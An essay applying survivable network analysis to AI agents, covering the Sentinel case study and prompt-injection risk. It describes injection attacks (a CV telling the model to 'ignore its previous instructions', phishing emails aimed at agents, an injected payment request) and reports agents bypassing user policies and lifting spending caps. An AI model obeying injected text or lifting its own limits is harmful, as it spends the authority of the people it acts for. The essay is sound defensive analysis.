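# Survivable Network Analysis Applied to AI Agents: Essential Services, Attack Scenarios and the Limits of the Method

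## AI agents, delegated authority and survivability

Survivable network analysis is a method for deciding which parts of a computer system to protect first. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors, published it between 1998 and 2000, when companies and government agencies were moving their daily business onto large networks. Analysts first identify what an organisation must keep doing while its systems are under attack, before they examine individual machines and programs. AI agents are much newer systems in which a language model with tools and memory chooses and carries out actions over several steps. Organisations now let agents read mail, change records and pay bills, so they must also decide which parts of these systems to examine first.

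### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of writing, not from rules written by a programmer. On its own it cannot send an email or move money. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists three further parts. Instructions define the agent's role and its limits. Tools let the model act on the outside world, for instance by querying a database or editing a file. Memory carries information from one task to the next, such as a user's preferences.

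*MalTool* (2026), a study of attacks through malicious tools, adds the user's credentials to these. Credentials are the passwords and keys the agent uses to reach outside services on the user's behalf. They are often stored in an ordinary file on the same device as the memory, and a tool can inherit the agent's access to that file. Most deployments also need a log of what the agent read, which tools it called and what values it passed to them. Without one, nobody can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.

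*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) follows a single request through a cooking assistant. The user types "find me a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients." The software around the model combines this request with the instructions and anything in memory, such as a note about the user's diet, and passes the whole text to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here, it calls for a search for healthy vegetarian dinners. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again, and the model asks the user to pick a recipe. In further rounds, the assistant fetches the list of ingredients, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. A real assistant would need credentials for the ordering step, because the grocer has to accept the order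 as coming from the customer.

Siu and colleagues write each round as

*aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)*

where *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, *f* is the model, *p* is the user's request, *Trₜ₋₁* is the sequence of all earlier actions and their results, and *Mₜ* is the memory. The tilde means that the action is a sample, so the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. The terms to the right of the bar matter even more for security. A recipe that a stranger posted on a blog enters through *Tr* and reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's own request.

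### Delegated authority

A permission is one action an agent may take on one resource, such as releasing a payment from a particular account. Delegated authority is the set of permissions an agent holds and uses on behalf of a person or an organisation. If a finance manager gives an agent access to the company's bank portal so that it can pay approved invoices, the bank treats every payment the agent releases as the company's own.

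People delegate tasks in ordinary language, but computers check much cruder permissions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of "summarize and send the report", an instruction that states a goal and leaves the model to work out the operations. The permission behind it may simply allow the agent to send email, without specifying the report, recipient or task. The agent then has more authority than the user meant to give it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to call a tool should count only as a proposal, which another part of the system must then authorise.

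In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. All three let developers restrict which tools the model can use, but none checks the values in a particular call against a policy by default before running it. Developers can add this check themselves. Without it, an agent with permission to issue refunds can issue one to any account whose number has the right format. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's standard code accepted a call that switched the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic had written that call in advance, so the demonstration shows that the check is missing but not how often a live model would produce such a call.

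Limits that users set for an agent do not always hold, because the agent may be able to change them itself. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed the user's policies and lifted spending caps.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

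The candidate never had or needed access to the recruiter's system. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to how developers build agents, which generally requires combining trusted instructions and outside data into one input. Older software had a similar problem, in which an attacker could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database cannot run data as a command. A language model does not separate the two. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which is why David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

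An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. When CAISI tested an agent that ran on a model from October 2024, five kinds of injected task succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% when the testers made 25 attempts. The model is old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but repeated attempts help wherever an agent's output varies and the attacker loses almost nothing by failing.

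Criminals have started using prompt injection. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for human readers. Later that month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, described an invoice-fraud campaign that had added prompt injection aimed at email agents.

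An injected instruction does little harm through an agent that can only write summaries, but it becomes dangerous when the agent holds authority that the attacker lacks. Since 1988, computer scientists have used the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes the original case as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in a system directory that also contained the company's billing file. A user with no right to write to that file gave its name to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

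The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. They later gave the program permission to write in the directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. From then on it ran with its own permissions, for the statistics, and the user's, for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

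Surapani and colleagues retell the story with an AI agent. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent, which handles finance, without indicating that the original task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. The log may not help much, because actions under a trusted agent's identity leave records that appear legitimate, as ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, warns in guidance with five partner agencies.

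Hardy could redesign the compiler to keep its two sources of authority separate. David C doubts that anyone can do the same inside a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Capabilities could still limit what those tools accept from the model, but they would not stop the model from sending a wrong request under authority it legitimately holds.

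### What survivability means

In *Survivable Network Analysis Method*, Mead, Ellison and colleagues at the SEI (2000) similarly acknowledge that no amount of security can guarantee that attackers will stay out of a network. They define survivability as a system's capability to fulfil its mission, in time, despite attacks, failures or accidents. The mission is the set of high-level goals the system exists to serve. In their usage, any organisation with objectives has a mission, military or not, even if nobody has written the objectives down.

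Their main illustration is a financial system that shuts down for 12 hours. If a hurricane has cut power across a wide area, and the system keeps its data intact and confidential and resumes essential services after the emergency, one can reasonably judge that it fulfilled its mission. If the same system shuts down without warning for 12 hours on an ordinary day, it has failed its mission even if the data are just as safe, because its customers lose services they had every reason to count on. Uptime figures cannot distinguish the two cases, since both outages last equally long. Somebody has to judge what users were entitled to expect under the circumstances, and an organisation does better to settle that before an outage than during one.

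Under this definition, a system survives if it still fulfils its mission, even if it loses particular components. Mead and colleagues add that the ability to deliver essential services should not depend on any single store of information, computation or communication link. For a company whose agent pays invoices, the mission might be to pay suppliers the right amount by the due date. If staff switch the agent off after an attack and pay the urgent invoices by hand, the mission has survived without the agent.

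Timeliness is part of the definition because a correct result can arrive too late to be useful. The SEI's example is a defensive missile system that an attack slows down until the target is out of range. The same requirement limits how cautious a system can be. Mead and colleagues point out that the threat of an attack can hurt a system as badly as a real one if the system cuts back its functions and diverts resources to watching for trouble. If a company suspended its payment agent at every suspicious email, attackers could stop the agent just by sending such emails.

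The definition also covers attacks, failures and accidents together. In the SEI's usage, an attack has an intelligent adversary behind it, a failure comes from a deficiency in the system or in something it depends on, and an accident is a random event such as a natural disaster. Mead and colleagues do not treat the three as cleanly separable, because people often cannot tell them apart when they must respond. Mead and colleagues instead judge an event by its effect and require recovery to work whether or not anyone finds the cause. This approach suits agents fairly well. If a payment goes to the wrong account, it may take days to find out whether the cause was an injected instruction, a misread invoice or an outdated supplier record, but the finance team has to stop the payment and check the others that same afternoon.

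Survivability differs from security in the narrower sense of preventing break-ins. It allows for an intruder getting in and concerns which services continue, to what standard, and how soon the rest return. The financial system that went down on an ordinary day failed its mission, even if nobody had broken into it. An intruder who takes over a machine that no essential service uses has breached its security without affecting the mission. Mead and colleagues still include resistance to attack among their aims, along with recognising damage and recovering from it.

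To apply the definition, the SEI devised a four-step method that identifies an organisation's essential services, traces attacks through the system and only then selects what to protect. The SEI designed it for networks in which an intruder might disable some machines while others kept running. In an agent, the same model often reads email from strangers and decides whom to pay, and its behaviour comes from training, which architecture diagrams don't describe. Can a method built for networks of servers be used to decide what to examine first in an agent deployment?

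## How survivable network analysis works, with the Sentinel case

Whether the method suits agents depends on what analysts do at each step and what they have to know beforehand. *A Case Study in Survivable Network System Analysis* (Ellison, Linger and colleagues, 1998) is a complete worked example of the method applied to Sentinel, software for managing mental-health treatment.

Mental-health providers often coordinated care through handwritten forms and informal conversations, which took up a lot of their time. To replace the paper, the company CarnegieWorks was building Vigilant, a system with about 22 subsystems and a shared database of patients and providers. Sentinel was the subsystem for treatment plans. A plan lists a patient's problems, the goals of treatment, and actions such as medication and therapy, and a team of providers from several organisations carries it out. Master's students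 in software engineering at Carnegie Mellon had developed a prototype, and Sentinel was just entering implementation when the SEI analysed it.

The method has four steps. Analysts define the system, identify its essential services and the components that deliver them, work out which components an intruder could damage, and then look for ways to protect the components that are both essential and vulnerable.

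### Step 1: the mission and the architecture

The analysts used Sentinel's requirements documents to draw up six usage scenarios, each briefly describing how a legitimate user obtains a service. In four of them, a provider enters a new treatment plan, updates a plan, views a plan or changes the medication in it. In another, a provider sets up or changes a patient's treatment team, and in the remaining one, an administrator views a summary of an organisation's current plans. The analysts also noted what Sentinel had to guarantee in each scenario. For instance, when a provider views a plan, Sentinel has to ensure that the plan shown is current and valid.

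They took the architecture from the design documents. Users work through a screen interface that lies outside Sentinel, because several Vigilant subsystems share it. Their requests reach one of five components through an application programming interface (API), which other programs use to call Sentinel. The treatment plan builder creates plans, and the validator checks that they are complete and consistent. The reporting engine displays plans but cannot change them. The action team builder sets up treatment teams, and the list manager keeps track of patients, providers and organisations. The components use a set of business rules and the database, which other subsystems also use.

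The analysts then traced each scenario through the architecture, a step Mead and colleagues call mental execution. Without running the software, the analysts worked out which component received a request, where the request went next, and which records it read or changed. The method therefore works on a system that exists only as a design, as long as the design is accurate.

### Step 2: what has to keep working

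In step 2, the analysts and CarnegieWorks staff chose the services that had to continue during an attack. They considered Sentinel's mission, the consequences of losing each service, and whether users had an alternative. Only one of the six scenarios, viewing a treatment plan, qualified. Providers need to see a plan immediately in an emergency, such as a dangerous problem with a patient's medication. Ellison and colleagues judged that the other five could wait for hours or even days.

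They give that one reason for all five, but it is more convincing for some than for others. An administrator's summary can wait. But changing a patient's medication sounds as urgent as viewing it, and the scenario mentions unforeseen complications and side effects. The likely explanation is that a doctor can make an urgent change on paper and enter it in Sentinel later, but cannot safely make the change without knowing what the patient already takes.

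The analysts also chose one essential asset, the treatment plans. The system must prevent anyone from changing or reading them without permission. CarnegieWorks could rebuild its other records, such as the lists of teams, organisations and providers, hours or days after an attack without lasting harm. A service and an asset can fail separately. If an intruder has altered the dosage in a plan, a provider who can open it during the attack is worse off than one who cannot.

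Tracing how a user views a plan identified the reporting engine, the database and their supporting components as Sentinel's essential components. According to Ellison and colleagues, this step did much to limit the scope of the analysis and the number of changes the client had to consider.

### Step 3: what an intruder could damage

The analysts next selected five intrusions to represent the kinds of attack Sentinel might face, and traced them through the same architecture.

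In one attack scenario, an intruder gets into the database server by posing as a legitimate program and swaps the patient IDs on two treatment plans. Each plan is still complete and consistent but now belongs to the wrong patient. The trace showed that Sentinel checked a plan only when a provider entered it.

In another intrusion scenario, an insider reads or changes plans through another program that shares the database. Sentinel's security relied on each program having exclusive permission to write to its own tables. If that assumption failed, the insider could make changes that looked consistent.

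An intruder could also use a terminal that a provider had left logged in. Some terminals were in public areas, which the designers had not considered. Asking users to log in repeatedly would have reduced the risk, but the analysts expected most users to object.

The remaining two intrusions are cruder. In one, an intruder corrupts large parts of the database, so providers can no longer trust any plan and might lose access to all of them during a long recovery. In the other, an intruder deletes the Sentinel software or blocks access to it. CarnegieWorks had assumed that Sentinel would be available when people needed it, but the architecture included nothing to ensure this.

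### Step 4: softspots and the Survivability Map

A softspot is a component that is both essential and compromisable. The SEI defines these terms in words, which translate directly into sets. Let *T(u)* be the components on the trace of usage scenario *u*, and let *R(i)* be the components that intrusion *i* can reach and damage. Then

*E = ⋃ T(u)*, taken over the essential usage scenarios

*C = ⋃ R(i)*, taken over the selected intrusions

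*softspots = E ∩ C*

For Sentinel, *E* contains the reporting engine, the stored treatment plans and their supporting components. Four of the intrusions damage the stored plans, and the one that deletes the software affects every software component. Ellison and colleagues therefore named the reporting engine and the stored plans as softspots. The action team builder is in *C* but not in *E*, so it is not a softspot. Because one intrusion affected all the software, the list of softspots depended almost entirely on the choice of essential service. Mead and colleagues later encountered attacks that made every essential component a softspot.

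Adding an essential service or an intrusion never shrinks either union, so it may create new softspots but can't remove any. If the analysts overlook something in step 2 or step 3, the system will look safer than it is, and step 4 will not correct the mistake.

The intersection also discards useful information, because it does not record which intrusion threatens which component. The Survivability Map keeps this information. It has a row for each intrusion and a column each for resistance, recognition and recovery, and every cell sets the current protection beside the recommended one. These are three of Sentinel's five rows, slightly reworded:

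| Intrusion | | Resistance | Recognition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder swaps the patient IDs of two validated plans | Current | Users need two passwords to reach a plan | The database logs changes; a provider may notice a wrong plan | Built-in database recovery and a backup scheme |
| | Recommended | Add strong authentication in a new security layer | Add a cryptographic checksum when validating a plan; verify it on retrieval | Add a recovery mode to the user interface for finding and restoring incorrect plans |
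| Unauthorised person uses a logged-in terminal | Current | None, though the intruder can reach only that user's plans | None, except an unusual number of refused requests | List the changes made in the user's name and undo each by hand |
| | Recommended | Log users out after a short time in uncontrolled areas | Add logging, access control and a threshold for illegal requests | Write a recovery procedure and support it in the user interface |
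| Intruder corrupts the database | Current | The database's own security model | None, unless a provider happens to recognise a corrupted plan | Find a clean backup or rebuild the plans from scratch |
| | Recommended | Run live copies of the database that check one another | Add and verify checksums on records | Back up more often |

To fill in the current protections, the analysts followed each intrusion's trace towards the softspots and recorded what would hinder the intruder, what would reveal the damage and what would repair it. An intruder looking for particular plans at the unattended terminal would be refused many times, and the analysts assumed that somebody would hear of the refusals and become suspicious. Ellison and colleagues point out that Sentinel cannot recognise the intrusion if this assumption is wrong. The analysts also had no details of how the developers would implement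 the protective components, so they assumed that people would find and fix any flaws over time. They still recommended more resistance where some already existed, because they expected the existing protection to weaken.

### One fix for several intrusions

After filling in the rows, the analysts looked for single changes that would help against several intrusions. The best example is the cryptographic checksum, a short code that software calculates from the contents of a plan. If anyone alters the plan, the code no longer matches. An intruder with access to the database could recalculate an ordinary checksum after changing the plan, so the calculation must use a secret that the intruder lacks. To catch a swap, the checksum must cover both the patient's ID and the treatment.

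Ellison and colleagues proposed calculating the checksum when the validator approves a plan. The validator would check each plan again when it was retrieved from the database, and would use idle time to check stored plans that nobody had requested. These checks would alert providers to swapped IDs, changes that an insider had made through another program, and large-scale corruption. Checksums would also speed up recovery from the insider's changes, because staff could scan for plans that fail the check and restore the last correct version of each. Under the existing design, they would have had to discard the data and start over, or find an early backup and verify every entry.

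The checksum does not protect against an intruder at an unattended terminal, because it doesn't identify who entered a plan. The intruder works through Sentinel itself, so Sentinel would validate the altered plan and give it a correct checksum. Sentinel would be acting as a confused deputy, with the absent provider's authority. The Map relies on shorter timeouts, logging and access control to address this intrusion.

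If an intruder deletes the Sentinel software, staff notice at once because the system stops working, and the analysts recommended nothing further for recognition. For recovery, they suggested a spare copy on CD and a small separate program that could keep the one essential service, retrieving plans, available while Sentinel was down. The revised architecture diagram places this program outside the original system, with its own minimal interface and reporting engine. Providers could not use it to edit plans or reorganise teams, but the analysts had already decided that those tasks could wait.

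Some recommendations were not on the diagram. The analysts wanted the developers to verify the database's security model again whenever they added or integrated a module, which is a change in how people work. Other recommendations went into the requirements, which had contained very little about security. One proposed requirement was that a provider should be able to view a plan within "xx seconds" normally and "yy seconds (minutes)" during recovery. Ellison and colleagues left others to fill in the numbers, and left the system's architect to decide which recommendations were worth their cost.

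### The working procedure

By 2000 the SEI was analysing systems for clients, and Mead and colleagues set out a standard procedure. The SEI usually sends three people. The client provides four to six, including the system's architect, a lead designer, owners who know how the system serves the business, and users who know how people work with it in practice. The client's team leader needs enough authority to bring in the right people and make sure they take part.

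At a planning meeting, the two teams agree on the system, its boundaries and a schedule. The client supplies documents on the mission, the users, the operating procedures and the architecture. The architecture includes people, so administrators, developers and maintenance staff count as components. In the next sessions, the client explains the system, and the two teams choose the essential services and trace them. Time and money usually limit the list to the three or four most important services and assets.

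The SEI team then drafts the intrusions on its own and brings them back for the client to check. Together they trace the intrusions and identify the softspots. The SEI team writes the recommendations and presents them to the client's management. A typical report sorts them by how soon the client can carry them out, from the first six months to more than 18 months, and roughly estimates the labour and equipment for each.

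The SEI chooses intrusions by considering who might attack. Mead and colleagues profile recreational hackers, disgruntled employees, activists, industrial spies and nation states, and compare their resources, patience, tools, willingness to take risks, access and objectives. An activist usually wants the public to know about an attack, for example, while a spy would prefer that the victim never find out. Suitable protection depends on the type of attacker. Firewalls and regular updates stop many opportunistic attacks, which are very common. Sophisticated attackers are rare but patient, and they often customise their tools for a single target. Mead and colleagues expect them to get past preventive measures, so recognition and recovery matter most against them.

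The attacks themselves follow three patterns, and in each the attacker gathers information, exploits a weakness and then does damage:

- **User access.** The attacker obtains the privileges of a user or an administrator, changes or reads data, and may edit the logs to hide the intrusion.
- **Component access.** The attacker needs no account and sends improper requests that crash a component or slow it down.
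- **Application content.** The attacker sends properly formatted data with harmful contents, such as a Word file with a damaging macro attached to an email.

After the Melissa virus spread through email attachments, the SEI paid particular attention to harmful content. In a sample recommendation to a client, Mead and colleagues warn that "One person's data is another's program." Prompt injection also fits the application-content pattern, but it uses hidden instructions to a model instead of a macro.

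### What the method needs

Mead and colleagues ask clients to choose a system with clear boundaries. The analysts must understand every interface and connection, including network connections. This is a strict condition for a method whose developers were worried about networks that nobody fully controls or can see. The analysts can work with incomplete documents because people who know the system can usually fill the gaps during the sessions, but the analysts can't trace an intrusion through a connection that nobody in the room knows about.

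The method also needs a good supply of realistic intrusions. The SEI could draw on its CERT Coordination Center, which had long experience of analysing break-ins and kept a knowledge base of them. Mead and colleagues focused on intrusions partly to use this experience. They maintain that the method applies equally well to failures and accidents, though all five of Sentinel's damage scenarios are intrusions. *The Survivable Network Analysis Method*, a set of SEI slides from 2001, lists the intrusion knowledge base as an input to the analysis, alongside the system's requirements and architecture. A team without comparable records could still follow the four steps, but step 3 would depend on its members' imagination.

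### The evidence and the admitted limits

The evidence that the method works is thin. CarnegieWorks reacted positively to the Sentinel recommendations, and Ellison and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adds significant value. They also say the recommendations were easier to adopt because they refined the existing architecture instead of requiring a redesign. Both points concern whether a client will accept the advice. Ellison and colleagues write that the method's success depends on producing a system that is more survivable "by some set of measures", but they did not measure Sentinel before or after, and could hardly have done so because the developers had only begun to implement it.

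Mead and colleagues add that the SEI had applied the method successfully to commercial and government systems, but again they report no measured gain. The 2001 slides list benefits such as clearer requirements, earlier discovery of problems and better communication among the people involved. Bringing architects, owners and users together for several sessions could plausibly produce these benefits, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much came from the four steps and how much from the meetings.

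The method's developers acknowledged several weaknesses. They described intrusions in ordinary language, which is too loose for rigorous analysis or computation, and wanted a uniform notation. They needed better ways to represent large distributed systems without making the traces unmanageable. They also wanted standard metrics for survivability, "if indeed such metrics can be identified". Four years later, Westmark (2004), in *A Definition for Information System Survivability*, was still surveying the "standard or lack of standard methods" for defining and computing survivability. In 2008, the SEI itself wrote in *Survivability Assurance for System of Systems* that existing analysis methods offered no way to focus on the problems of integrating several systems.

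### Attempts to measure survivability

The SEI's wording became the de facto standard definition of network survivability, according to ResiliNetsWiki's annotated bibliography *Survivability*. But an engineer can't calculate anything from the phrase "fulfil its mission", and other computer scientists tried to make it more exact.

Knight and Sullivan (2000), in *On the Definition of Survivability*, argued that existing measures such as reliability and availability left out degraded service. They wanted designers to specify which reduced forms of a service are acceptable, when each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time users will put up with it. Knight and Sullivan developed the idea further with Elisabeth Strunk in 2003. Sterbenz, Hutchison and colleagues (2010), in *Resilience and survivability in communication networks*, give the formal definition as a set of six parts:

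*Survivability = {S, E, D, V, T, P}*

These letters are unrelated to the sets of components above. *S* is the set of acceptable services, including reduced ones. *E* describes how outside events can degrade the system, and *D* contains the values that *E* takes in practice. *V* ranks the services by their value under each condition in *D*. *T* lists the permitted switches from one service to another under a given condition, so it is a subset of *S × S × D*. *P* gives the probabilities with which the services must meet their dependability requirements.

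For Sentinel, *S* might contain the full system and the small program that only displays plans. *T* would allow a switch to the small program after an intruder had deleted the main software, and *P* would state how dependable each has to be. Engineers can test a system's survivability against a specification like this, but not against one with blanks marked "xx" and "yy". The client still has to choose the values without help from the definition.

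Jha and Wing (2001), in *Survivability Analysis of Network Systems*, worked on the traces instead. Their approach grew out of an earlier paper with Linger and Longstaff, two of the developers of the SEI's method. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the network, in which parts can fail or fall to an intruder, and states a property that should hold. In their banking example, one such property is that every cheque issued eventually clears:

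*AG(checkIssued → AF(checkCleared))*

*AG* means "in every state the system can reach", and *AF* means "eventually, whatever happens next". A model checker, a program that searches all the states of such a model, produces a graph of every sequence of events that breaks the property. This automatic search replaces the SEI's mental execution.

In a second phase, the engineer attaches probabilities to some of the events. Wing (2000) explains in *Towards a Science of Survivability* that these probabilities have to allow for dependence between failures, because an attacker can deliberately use one failure to trigger another. Where the engineer has no probability for an event, the calculation treats it as a choice by the environment and finds the worst case. The result is a number such as the lowest probability that a cheque will clear.

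The search could find things that people had missed, but it took much longer as models grew. Jha, Sheyner and Wing report in *Survivability Analysis of Networked Systems* that it found five new threat scenarios in a model of an investment bank's trading floor. A small network with one attacking computer and two targets took two seconds to analyse. An expanded version with five computers, four more kinds of attack and ordinary background traffic took four and a half hours. The model of an online trading start-up, at two million lines, was too large for the tool. Those times come from computers of about 2001, but faster machines only partly help because the number of states grows so fast with the size of a model.

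Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, consider hand-drawn attack graphs error-prone, and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They proved that their automatically generated graphs include every attack the model allows. But the model contains only the basic attack steps someone has written into it, so an unknown kind of step will be missing from the graph, just as it would be from the SEI's list of intrusions.

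The engineer also has to specify which property the model checker should check. In the banking example, someone had already decided that the property that mattered was clearing cheques. Wing left open whether the mission and its essential services are fundamental to survivability or merely useful as a design criterion.

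## Starting from the mission or from the component

Anyone securing an AI agent faces a practical version of the question Wing left open. They can start with the mission, as the SEI did with Sentinel, or start with the component they trust least, usually the language model, and try to make it harder to fool. Most organisations would like to do both, but the order matters because the first job tends to use up most of the time and money.

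### The case for the mission

Analysts who start from the mission have a reason to leave things out. In the Sentinel study, they set aside five of the six usage scenarios before considering any attacks. A team that starts from the model has no such basis for narrowing its analysis, even though most of the many ways a model can go wrong would do the organisation very little harm.

Making a model more robust also leaves its authority unchanged. Suppose a company's invoice agent can pay suppliers and also change their bank details, because the accounting software bundles the two permissions. A model that ignores every hidden instruction could still misread a letter and change the wrong account, or a clerk could ask it for the wrong change. If the company asks what paying suppliers requires, it may find that the agent never needed the extra permission. Removing it guards against both mistakes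 as well as hidden instructions to change bank details.

Tests of a model count failures without weighing them. If the same model runs an agent that summarises newsletters and another that releases payments, it brings the same test score to both, though a hijacked summary is a nuisance and a hijacked payment is a theft. A rough formula separates the two quantities:

*expected loss = N × p × L*

Expected loss is *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of times attackers get hostile text in front of the agent, *p* is the chance that the model follows it, and *L* is the average loss when it does. A more robust model lowers *p*, narrower permissions lower *L*, and halving either one halves the expected loss. But the company can be surer of *L*, because if its bank refuses to release more than £1,000 a day to the agent, that limit holds even against attacks nobody has thought of, while estimates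 of *p* come from attacks that testers have already tried.

OpenAI gave similar advice in March 2026. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, its guidance was to design the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. STPA-Sec, which the SEI tried out in a 2026 wargame, likewise begins with the losses an organisation cannot accept.

### What AI red teams examine

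Much of the published work on AI security starts with the model instead. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before real attackers do. In 2025 the SEI published a systematic review comparing red teaming of generative AI with the older practice of red teaming computer networks. The review covered 99 papers on AI and 69 on cybersecurity, and recorded which stages of a red-team exercise each paper described.

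The two groups barely overlapped. According to the summary of results in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no cybersecurity paper did. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, in which a team agrees its aims and rules with the client, and none reported scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens* lists threat modelling, tooling and impact assessment as the weaknesses the SEI identified in AI red teaming. A team that skips impact assessment, which means working out what harm a successful attack would do, can show that a model misbehaves without showing that anyone would be harmed.

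The review covers published research, which may differ from what companies do. Researchers are more likely to publish a new way to fool a model than an account of a planning meeting with a client. Even so, publishing habits alone can't easily explain why none of the 99 papers includes pre-engagement work.

Sinha and colleagues, three of whom work at the SEI, argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or through ordinary software, so a team that tests only one does not imitate a real attacker. Components that are each secure can combine into a vulnerable system, but engineers can also build a secure system out of insecure components with the right controls, which is a stronger reason to start from the mission. Sinha and colleagues also advise red teams to quantify the "business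 or mission value" of AI assets before testing starts, which is close to the second step of survivable network analysis.

Sinha and colleagues report an opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, which describes model failures that people struggle to predict or explain and flaws that no one knows how to patch. Their comparison with older unpatchable flaws is more persuasive. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry patches particular exploits, makes attacks harder and adds layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend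 the same approach for models, with designs that do not depend on a perfectly secure model.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of the practice. Red teaming began with Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and became a way to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. Testing a finished model comes too late for that. Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming a system at seven stages, from its inception to its retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. A company might then decide to have a person handle changes of bank details by telephone.

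Neither paper tests its proposal, for example by comparing how many serious weaknesses a combined team and a model-only team find. Majumdar and colleagues keep model testing as the second level of their framework, so they object only to its dominance.

### The case for the component

Hardening a model benefits everyone who uses it, whereas a survivable network analysis helps only the organisation that pays for it. A small firm that connects an agent to its email will probably never do such an analysis, but it gets a more robust model with the next update. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a gain in a cheap model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which is built for quick, repetitive work.

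Training can also reduce failures that involve no attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 5 and is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. This partly answers the objection about misread letters. A model that pauses before changing a bank account protects the company from some honest mistakes, but withholding permission to make the change would protect it more reliably.

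Recent releases count against another argument, that missions change faster than models and an analysis of essential services therefore soon goes out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Few companies changed their mission in those ten weeks. However, the list of tasks that staff hand to an agent does change quickly. If an employee connects the agent to the payroll system, last month's analysis won't cover payroll, whereas a hardened model keeps its resistance when it is given the new task.

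Model testing also produces numbers, so testers can run the same attacks against each new model and measure whether it has improved. The SEI had no such figures for Sentinel.

### What a prompt-injection score measures

Developers publish such numbers in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models through hidden instructions, then removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. The benchmark places these attacks in 37 scenarios in which the agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. A successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as leaking private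 data, destroying files or sending money.

The percentages below are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. These differences are large enough to matter to a deployer choosing between models. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, so a product that includes them may do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but also says the newer model is more likely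 than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

A low average still leaves room for a persistent attacker. Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs. If every attempt has that same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

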